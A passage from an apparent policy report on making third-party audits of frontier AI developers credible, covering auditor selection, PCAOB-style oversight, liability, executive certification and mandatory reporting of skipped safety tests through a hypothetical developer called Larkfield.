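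Rotating audit firms is a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors falsified their reports anyway. Changing firms does raise the risk of discovery, because the new auditor may find what its predecessor missed, but it also means that more people learn how a developer guards its weights. Changing the lead staff every few years would bring some of the benefit without involving another firm.

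Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. The rule should be stricter for auditors who join developers. An auditor who hopes to work for the company being audited has a reason to please it, even if a regulator assigned the audit and a central fund paid for it. A ban on joining that company for a year or two after the audit would weaken this incentive. For people who leave developers to become auditors, a long ban on all audit work would exclude many of the few people with the right skills. It would be enough to bar them from auditing their old company and to make them sell any shares in it before they start audit work.

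Brundage and colleagues also want to make disclosure of financial ties compulsory. Disclosure takes little effort and should cover more than fees, because developers also give evaluators grants, free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator that would otherwise have to buy computing power may depend on those credits as much as on cash. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know either. Epoch later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role sooner. Disclosure would have let readers take the funding into account when judging the test results, though Epoch would have been just as dependent on OpenAI. For an official audit, the regulator should ban gifts from the firm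 being audited and allow only the model access and computing power that the audit needs.

### Can a lottery work with five auditors?

More than 30 auditing firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment. If a dozen frontier developers shared only five auditors, each auditor would have two or three clients and could get about 40 percent of its audit income from one of them. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards when one major client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years in a row. An AI auditor could hardly stay below 15 percent, so it would be dangerous to let developers choose their own auditors.

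A draw among five firms might have only one eligible candidate, for example if two had recently worked for Larkfield and only one of the others could test for biological risks. Larkfield could not replace that firm with a more lenient one, so the auditor would have little to fear from an honest report. But the auditor could charge whatever it liked, which is another reason for the regulator to set the rates. The risk to independence is greater when Larkfield can choose between two or three qualified firms and let each know that the others are available.

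The benefit therefore comes mainly from taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Random selection also protects against a regulator that favours a friendly auditor or gives in to a company that asks for one. The regulator should draw lots when several teams qualify, but if only one or two do, it could choose on skill and publish its reasons.

Auditors would need more than a year to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where clients take time to get to know, as in financial auditing. A fixed three-year term with no immediate renewal would give the auditor time to learn, and it could not extend its contract by going easy on the developer. The lead staff could change partway through the term to limit the familiarity between auditors and clients that Short and her colleagues found in factory audits.

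Developers would still have ways to reward a friendly auditor. Many organisations that could audit AI developers also test models for them voluntarily, and Larkfield could cancel that work after a critical report. The auditor should have to give up other work for Larkfield during the term and for some time afterwards, much as American accountants cannot do most consulting for the companies they audit. The audit fee would have to be high enough to make that worthwhile. Even then, an auditor that could not lose the client and received the same fee for any report would have little financial reason to look hard for problems unless someone checked its work.

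## Who checks the auditors?

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly checked one another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and approved its quality controls, just as the Enron fraud was coming to light. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) now registers the firms, inspects their work and can fine those that break its rules.

### How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

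Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public company clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. The firm has no say in which audits they examine. They choose some at random, but most because something could easily have gone wrong, for example if the client's business is complex. In 2025 they examined 64 audits at each of the "Big Four" firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

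For each audit they review, the inspectors pick a few areas, such as revenue or inventory. They read the working papers, which record what the auditors tested and why they reached their conclusions, and interview the staff who did the work. If they find a possible problem that the firm can't explain, they describe it in a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing.

The firm then sees a draft report and has 30 days to contest it before the board. After that, it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the findings. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, describes these appeals in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The appeals are confidential, so the public doesn't learn which findings a firm had removed.

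Part I.A of the published report lists the audits with the most serious deficiencies, those in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The client's accounts may still be correct. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's papers and the client's public disclosures but have no direct access to the client's books or managers. This makes an inspection weaker than the back-checks in Gujarat, where engineers repeated the measurements. A PCAOB inspector can show that an auditor skipped a test, but would struggle to catch one who made up a plausible result.

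Criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains staff or rewards partners, go into Part II, which is secret at first. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, the public never sees a criticism that the firm fixes to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the board can publish it, as the PCAOB (2026) did with parts of two older reports in September. This gives firms a good reason to fix problems quickly, but a company could hire an auditor during those 12 months without knowing about a serious weakness, unless the auditor disclosed it.

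Inspectors can also refer a case for discipline. The board then has to prove a violation separately, because an inspection finding isn't a legal ruling. Disciplinary cases stay confidential until they settle or reach a final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has complained that firms "slow roll" cases to delay publicity by several years, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

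### What do the deficiency rates measure?

The table shows the share of the six largest firms' inspected audits that had a Part I.A deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
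| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms the board inspected, the rate rose from 34 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, according to the SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards*. It fell to 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66 percent of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

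Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the American audits they examined in 2023, but that figure can't be applied to all audits because inspectors choose ones they expect to have problems. Suppose a firm does 100 difficult audits, of which 30 percent are deficient, and 900 simple ones, of which 5 percent are. Its true deficiency rate is 7.5 percent. If inspectors examine 40 difficult audits and 20 simple ones, they should find about 13 deficient audits out of 60, or 22 percent. If they examine 20 difficult and 40 simple audits the next year, the rate should fall to about 13 percent even though the quality of the firm's work hasn't changed.

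Firms can also bias the results in their own favour. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who spent 40 years at EY, said that firms work out which audits are likely to be inspected and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers", according to Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*. If so, the risky audits that inspectors see may be in better shape than those they don't.

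Kramer doubts that the Big Four's combined rate really fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in a year. He calculates that it would have been between 14 and 17 percent if earlier trends had continued. He puts the odds of a drop this large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, but this doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after the firms complained. One of his reasons is that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. He admits that he is speculating. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, so favouritism towards the Big Four is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

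Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems and use individual audits to test whether those systems work. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argued that the board can't learn enough about a large firm from a "non-statistical sample" of its audits. He is right about the sample, but a system can look sound in a firm's written policies and still fail in practice. He has pointed out himself that technical experts at Andersen gave the partner in charge of the Enron audit the correct accounting answer and the partner ignored them. Inspectors would be more likely to discover that by reading the Enron file than Andersen's policies.

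### Do inspections improve audits?

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox tested this in a 2017 paper on audits of internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. They compared audit firms where inspectors found more deficiencies with firms where they found fewer, before and after the inspections. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given year. The firms with more deficiencies later issued more adverse opinions on their clients' controls.

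DeFond and Lennox found that those auditors also issued more adverse opinions to clients that deserved them because their accounts contained errors at the time. This is evidence that the auditors had not simply become more cautious and failed clients that deserved to pass. Audit fees rose too, which suggests that the auditors were doing more work.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett looked at investors instead, in a 2020 paper. The new inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the researchers could compare companies already under the new system with companies that were not. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This doesn't prove that the figures were more accurate, although investors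 lose money if they often misjudge them.

In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Unlike Duflo and colleagues, who randomly assigned back-checks in Gujarat, none of these researchers could assign inspections at random. But they used different methods and all found signs of improvement, so inspections probably improve audits.

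### KPMG gets the list

KPMG had done badly in PCAOB inspections when it hired Brian Sweet from the board in 2015. He brought confidential documents, including a list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. A former colleague, Cynthia Holder, gave him more information before she joined KPMG. Another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, then leaked inspection plans for 2016 and 2017 while hoping for a job at the firm.

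KPMG staff used the 2016 list to go back over audits they had already signed. Auditors had 45 days after issuing an opinion to finish assembling their files, so the staff could still improve the working papers before the inspectors arrived. In early 2017, a KPMG partner who had received a tip about an inspection reported the tip inside the firm, and KPMG then told the regulators.

Federal prosecutors charged six people in 2018, and KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training tests, and that some had tampered with a server to lower the pass mark.

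The leak let KPMG concentrate on a few dozen audits and neglect the rest, so the board could no longer treat the results as a fair sign of how the firm usually worked. A supervisor can reduce the risk of leaks by telling very few people which audits it has selected, and telling them late. KPMG's main sources had moved to the firm or wanted to, so a supervisor can also make inspectors wait a year or two after leaving before they work for a firm they inspected.

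### The PCAOB in 2026

Inspectors also depend on politicians for their budgets. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC (2026) then cut the board's budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and the chairman's pay by 52 percent. It also replaced most of the board. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB planned to close the office that represents investors. Law360 reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* that the PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

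Discipline declined before most of these changes. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by about half to $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The SEC has since set up a unit for accounting and auditing misconduct (Greenberg Traurig, *SEC Creates Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit in Enforcement Division*, 2026). The unit might make up for some of the decline, and the SEC can disclose its cases sooner than the PCAOB can.

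The PCAOB is still active. On 30 September a federal court ruled in its favour in a case brought by two anonymous auditors facing discipline (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the board moved to strip 97 firms of their registration, the largest such group in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). It also divided its enforcement staff into five units, one of them named the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). Despite that unit's name, the board does not supervise safety audits of AI models, because its legal job is to oversee audits of public companies and brokers.

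### The implants that no auditor tested

Financial inspectors at least examine the auditor's files. The failure at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, was that the auditor never examined the product. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP's implants from 1997. Its job was to review PIP's quality system and design documents, which specified a medical-grade silicone.

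PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants. PIP's staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

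Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should pay. One German woman argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to do everything necessary to find out. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the woman's claim that year. In another PIP case in 2020, the same German court accepted that a notified body could be liable to injured patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

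In France, too, the rulings changed on appeal. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that it had followed the rules and was itself a victim of PIP's fraud.

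The European Commission had changed its advice to notified bodies in 2013, long before the court cases ended. It recommended surprise visits at least once every three years, product tests, and a comparison of the raw materials a company buys with the number of products it makes. The 2017 medical device regulation made surprise visits compulsory, but only once every five years. Comparing purchases with output would probably have exposed PIP, because it did not buy enough approved silicone to fill the implants it sold. An AI auditor could similarly check a developer's list of completed safety tests against records of the computing power those tests used.

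### An auditor of auditors for AI

Neither Illinois nor California has assigned an agency to re-examine AI audits. California will be able to suspend an independent verification organization for false statements, but the text on GovBuddy doesn't require anyone to look for them. The state would probably learn about a bad audit only from a complaint or after an accident.

Brundage and colleagues propose that policymakers create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards with the government's final approval, inspect auditors' work, and fine or disqualify those that broke the rules. Until such a body exists, they want AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to pay for public reviews of audit quality. Such reviews would be better than none, but a reviewer without legal powers could see only what auditors and developers chose to show it.

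The new body would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists that developers and auditors want to hire. Brundage and colleagues favour a nonprofit partly because it could pay more than the government does. But the PCAOB is also a nonprofit, and the SEC was able to halve the PCAOB chairman's pay. The law should protect the new body's pay and funding from sudden cuts so that it can keep good staff.

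Brundage and colleagues suggest that the body have varied sources of funding and a board whose members could be appointed and removed by several governments, so that no single government controls it. This would make the body more independent but much slower to set up, since those governments would first have to agree. A single state could start sooner and let others join later. Brundage and colleagues also want the board to include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. The body's inspectors would need to understand both industries, so the KPMG case is a strong argument for restricting the jobs they can take afterwards.

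A second team could easily repeat some parts of an AI audit, such as counting the accounts in Larkfield's archived access logs or rerunning the cyberattack tests on the same version of the model. The team would have to allow for some variation in the test results, because models don't always give the same answer. Judgments, such as whether the eleven-day trial broke the protocols, would be harder to check. The supervisor could give another auditor the same evidence without revealing the first auditor's conclusion. If good auditors often disagreed, that would be a reason to clarify the standard before punishing anyone.

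Checks on auditors won't work if the evidence is gone, and Illinois lets developers forbid note-taking. The law should require auditors to keep full working papers and give the supervisor access to them. If necessary, the papers could stay in a locked room or on a secure computer at the developer's office. Developers should also have to keep a copy of the exact model the auditors tested.

Unlike the PCAOB, an AI supervisor could review every audit, because there would be only a dozen or so a year. Nobody could then gain an advantage by learning which audits it had picked. It would only have to keep secret which tests it planned to repeat.

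### Would liability help?

Courts have long worried about making auditors pay for every mistake. In 1931, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for carelessness, because any number of strangers might rely on the same report. The lender could still sue for fraud.

Some evidence suggests that liability affects what auditors report. Divya Anantharaman, Jeffrey Pittman and Nader Wans found in a 2016 paper that auditors of struggling companies were more likely to warn of possible failure in American states where the law exposed auditors to more liability. Some of those warnings may have been defensive, since an auditor rarely gets sued for warning about a company that survives.

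Tougher rules can also drive auditors away, though this isn't always a loss. DeFond and Lennox reported in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the public company market after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from new auditors. Frontier AI could not withstand a similar loss, because it may have only about five capable auditors.

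Unlimited liability for honest mistakes would probably drive away the auditors most able to pay damages. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million from an audit and has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion for missing something. A large accounting firm that could pay the full amount would have an expected loss of $10 million, so it would refuse the work. A small company with $500,000 in the bank could accept it, because it could never pay more than it had. Developers would be left with auditors that had few assets, and victims would get almost nothing.

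Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", which would protect auditors from some legal claims if they acted in good faith and followed established best practice. Lawmakers could also cap damages for carelessness and require auditors to carry insurance up to the cap. Insurers would then have a reason to check auditors, but coverage might be hard to find because some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks. The cap should not apply to an auditor that knowingly signs a false report. An honest firm can avoid that liability by telling the truth, so it has little reason to leave the market.

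## What must be reported, and to whom?

California's new cybersecurity rules require many companies to undergo a yearly audit, but the state will collect only a signed statement that the audit took place. Other regulators ask for the auditor's report or the company's plan to fix the faults the auditor found.

A company's own statement proves what the company claimed and who made the claim. That helps a prosecutor if the claim turns out to be false, but the official who receives the statement can't tell from it whether the claim is true. An auditor's report is an outsider's evidence, but it covers only what the auditor examined, up to the day the work ended. A correction plan shows that the company knows about a fault and has promised to fix it.

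Suppose Larkfield states in January that its access controls follow its protocols. In June its auditors report four extra accounts that can copy the model's weights, and Larkfield produces a plan to close them by the end of July. None of this proves that the accounts are closed in August, so somebody has to check the access settings again.

Illinois requires an auditor's report that includes any recommendations, but does not require the developer to respond to them. The EU's platform law requires platforms to respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month.

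### How sure is the auditor?

The EU requires platform audits to provide reasonable assurance, which accountants distinguish from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor tests the company's controls and inspects original records. It can then state that, in its opinion, the company complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly questions staff and looks for figures that seem out of place. It can then state only that it noticed nothing to suggest that the company had failed to comply, which could be true merely because the auditor did little work.

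If Larkfield had invented a test result, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the head of testing, read a summary and find nothing wrong. An auditor giving reasonable assurance should ask for the raw results and compare their dates with the release log.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) does not specify either level. The auditor must describe its methods, so an expert reader could judge how far to trust the conclusion. But two developers could publish similar verdicts based on very different amounts of checking.

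Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", based largely on how much the auditor must trust the company. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the developer. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Stating the level in an audit report would be useful because it would warn readers that even a careful auditor at the first level could miss a well-planned lie.

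### How Facebook kept passing

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had misled users about privacy. Its order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an outside professional to assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC.

In 2014 a researcher named Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz app to collect data on as many as 87 million people, and he passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Only about 270,000 people had installed the app. The rest were their friends, whose data Facebook let apps collect at the time. Facebook learned about the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015. PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2015 and again for the two years to February 2017. Both times it concluded that the controls gave reasonable assurance that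 users' information was protected.

PwC was assessing controls that Facebook had designed. A company can publish a rule against selling data and make every developer accept it without ever finding out what they do with the data. PwC had noticed a similar weakness in 2013, when it found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether some phone makers followed its data rules, The New York Times reported in 2018. PwC passed the programme anyway, and the copy of the assessment that the FTC published left out this finding.

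The FTC had designed the reporting badly too. Facebook had to send it the first assessment but could keep later ones on file unless the agency asked for them. Facebook also didn't tell the FTC about Cambridge Analytica in 2015. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate in 2018 that the company had considered the case closed.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC now approves the assessor and can remove it. The assessor must gather and test its own evidence and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. It reports to the FTC and meets a committee of independent directors every quarter. If someone compromises the data of 500 or more users, the company must send details to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days.

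In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta, formerly Facebook, was contesting the agency's attempt to tighten the order again. The programme had changed along with the assessor, so the findings aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, but the FTC finally had an assessment it could act on.

### What executives put their names to

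The 2019 order also requires Zuckerberg to certify each quarter that the company's privacy programme complies, and each year that the company complies with the whole order. He faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies something he knows to be false.

This kind of personal certification became common in American business after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have told the auditors about significant weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by managers. The SEC can bring civil cases over false certifications.

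Section 906 also requires the same two officers to state that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances, and it makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it doesn't comply. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, rising to $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so "willfully".

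Prosecutors have to prove what the officer knew. Weston Smith, a former finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, pleaded guilty to false certification in 2003. His chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Executives often protect themselves by asking their managers to sign similar statements. At Larkfield, this would add a signed statement from the person who knew whether a test had taken place, though the practice can look like passing the blame.

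The New York Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) requires banks, insurers and other regulated firms to file a compliance report by 15 April each year. A firm must either certify that it "materially complied" with the rule during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. If it did not, it must list every section it failed to meet, describe how badly it failed, and either give a timeline for repairs or confirm that it has finished them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign the report, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

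The choice between two filings fixed a problem with the earlier rule. Before the 2023 amendment, a firm that discovered any breach could not certify compliance, even if the breach was small or the firm had repaired it quickly, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* An honest firm with one minor fault had no suitable form to file. But the new wording leaves firms some room for interpretation. JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* notes that the department has accepted that a firm may have violated the rule and still be able to certify material compliance.

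This New York rule sets no separate prison term for a false certificate, but the department can seek penalties under its general powers. It considers factors including whether the firm acted in good faith and whether it provided false information. In a 2021 case, the company paid rather than the person who had signed the certificate. National Securities Corporation, a broker that also sold insurance, agreed to pay $3 million for several violations, including certifying its compliance for 2019 when it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication.

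The California rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Elser's *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* (2026), and companies will start filing between 2028 and 2030, depending on their revenue. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* explains that the auditor must base its report on specific evidence, not management's assertions. The rule, as quoted in Mondaq's *Preparing for CCPA's Article 9*, also calls for a plan and timeframe for fixing the weaknesses.

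The certificate covers much less. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits*, an executive responsible for the audit attests, under penalty of perjury, that the company completed an audit and did not try to influence the auditor. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. But an executive can truthfully sign even if the auditor found serious weaknesses, because the certificate doesn't claim that the company is secure. The privacy agency doesn't automatically receive the report that lists those weaknesses.

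There is little evidence that signatures alone make companies more truthful. When the SEC ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their accounts in 2002, Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no noticeable market reaction to whether they had done so. Investors may already have known which companies to distrust, so the result is better evidence about the information in a certificate than about how signing affects an executive's behaviour.

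Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report but doesn't require the developer's executives to sign anything. New York's form, which makes the chief executive either certify compliance or list the failures, would suit AI developers best. Few of them will follow a long framework perfectly for a year, and having to make that choice gives the chief executive a reason to ask about failures.

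### When the auditor must tell the government

An executive's certificate won't reveal a problem the executive is hiding, so American securities law sometimes requires auditors to report outside the client company. Congress added this duty in 1995, as section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, partly to expose fraud before it caused losses and lawsuits, according to the Journal of Accountancy (1997).

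The procedure in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade, § 78j–1* begins when an auditor of a public company sees signs of an illegal act, even one too small to affect the accounts:

1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and what it could do to the company's accounts.
2. As soon as practicable, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
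3. The auditor reports formally to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify a non-standard audit opinion or the auditor's resignation.
4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but resigning does not excuse it from sending the report.

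If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should know by Wednesday. Nobody can win a private lawsuit against the auditor over the report's contents. If the auditor willfully fails to send the report, the SEC can impose a civil penalty.

The SEC receives fewer than ten of these reports a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* (2025). The number alone doesn't show whether the threat of a report persuades boards to act at the third step, which would be good news, or whether auditors find reasons to decide that one of the three conditions is missing.

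Food auditors have less discretion over what they report immediately. Under the federal programme for accredited auditors of foreign food facilities, they must immediately notify the FDA of any condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health. The notice identifies the facility and describes the condition. The auditor doesn't have to wait to see whether the company fixes it, and generally tells the company at the same time as the FDA or afterwards. Auditors have up to 45 days to submit an ordinary report on a regulatory audit.

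The duty applies even to consultative audits, which a food company commissions for its own use. A company that suspects a problem may therefore prefer to ask a consultant outside the programme. But contaminated food can reach shops before a board has time to meet. Financial fraud usually does its damage more slowly, so the extra days in section 10A are easier to justify.

### Larkfield skips a test

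Imagine that Larkfield's protocols require staff to test every new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. On 12 February 2029 Larkfield releases a model without running the test. Its auditors discover this on 5 March, while the model is in public use, and deliver their report on 29 June. The table shows what each group would learn under three reporting rules.

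| Reporting rule | The public | Larkfield's board | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted report, as in Illinois | By 29 July, a summary and a redacted report, which might mention only "a deviation in pre-release testing" | Whatever management passes on | By 29 July, the same redacted report |
| Full confidential report to the board and regulator | A shorter version, without sensitive details | On 29 June, which test Larkfield skipped and who approved the release | On 29 June, the same details as the board |
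| Immediate notice, followed by a full report | Nothing at first, unless the regulator issues a warning | By 6 March, that the test is missing; the full explanation in June | By 6 March, that the test is missing; the full explanation in June |

Larkfield would have a respectable argument for the redaction in Illinois, because announcing that nobody had tested a publicly available model for help with biological weapons might attract people who want that help. But this doesn't justify withholding the information from officials. The Illinois General Assembly does not expressly require the developer to show the full report even to its own board.

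No other Illinois report would reveal the skipped test sooner, because skipping a test is not one of the incidents that developers must report within 72 hours.

The regulator would learn what had gone wrong from a full confidential report, but by then the model would have been available for more than four months. If the missing test takes two weeks, an immediate notice could lead to a result before the end of March. The auditors might also have overlooked a test that another team ran under a different name, in which case Larkfield could send the results and the regulator could close the matter in a day. Such a false alarm does little harm as long as the notice is confidential.

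If auditors had to report every suspicion, officials would spend their time on trivial notices, and Larkfield's staff would stop volunteering information. The law should therefore list the few things auditors must report, such as a failure to test a model already in use for a catastrophic risk, or evidence that someone has stolen the weights.

For most of these triggers, the auditor could tell the board at once and give the company one business day to notify the regulator, as in section 10A. If the danger is immediate, the auditor should go directly to the regulator, as in food safety. Section 10A itself would be little help even if Larkfield were a public company, because the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois, $1 million, is unlikely to be material to the accounts of a company that large.

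An AI auditor would also need the legal protection that section 10A gives accountants. Illinois lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors and does not expressly exempt warnings to the state. Larkfield's auditors could therefore face a lawsuit for breach of contract if they warned the state.

### When a finding expires

Suppose Larkfield finally runs the test, the model passes, and the auditors confirm the result in June. In July the company trains the model further on scientific papers and connects it to software for designing proteins. The result is still true of the model the auditors checked, but a customer using the July version should not rely on that result.

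Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with a new review after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as how the model responds to outside software.

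Larkfield's auditors could state that the biology result applies only to this version of the weights, with these safeguards and without specialised laboratory software. The July changes would then invalidate that result, but not the finding about who may approve a release. Voiding the whole report after every update would leave Larkfield permanently unaudited, since developers change their systems all the time. Auditors and developers will still argue about which changes matter, but it would help to settle most of those arguments before the report comes out, when neither side knows which update is coming.

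Illinois requires annual audits but does not set an expiry date for individual findings. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but it does not have to ask the auditor whether last year's conclusions still apply. The law could require the developer to mark a published finding as out of date within a few days of breaking one of the finding's conditions.

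### Will candid reports be used in court?

A report describing Larkfield's skipped test would be strong evidence against the company if the model later helped somebody make a weapon. The law firm Cooley warns AI developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to consider legal privilege, which protects some confidential communications with lawyers. Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) also identifies disclosure risks in the requirement that companies keep their audit documents for five years after filing the certificate.

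Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, but an injured person could still sue for negligence and ask a court to make Larkfield hand over its copy of the report. Larkfield's lawyers would therefore have good reason to press the auditors for vague wording or ask them to deliver the worst findings orally.

Privilege would be a poor solution. A company can't easily claim that a report is confidential legal advice if the law requires it to publish a version. It might more easily claim privilege for a private rehearsal that its lawyers commission before the official audit. A rehearsal could be useful if Larkfield fixed what it found, but it would also let the company learn which records looked bad before the auditors asked for them. Either way, privilege would not hide the underlying facts, so a court could still ask whether and when Larkfield ran the test.

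Complete protection from lawsuits would go too far, because the people with the strongest claim against Larkfield would lose their best evidence. Federal banking law has a narrower rule that lets a bank give privileged documents to its regulator and still withhold them from others. A similar rule would let Larkfield hand over its lawyers' analysis of the skipped test without losing the right to withhold it from future plaintiffs.

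Regulators can also reduce penalties for companies that admit violations. Under a 1995 policy, the Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own voluntary audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, usually within 60. The policy excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires, so an AI regulator would have to adapt it for compulsory audits. It could offer Larkfield a smaller discount for admitting the omission before the auditors found it and running the test straight away. The discount should not reduce compensation for anyone the model had already harmed.

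## What counts as obstructing an audit?

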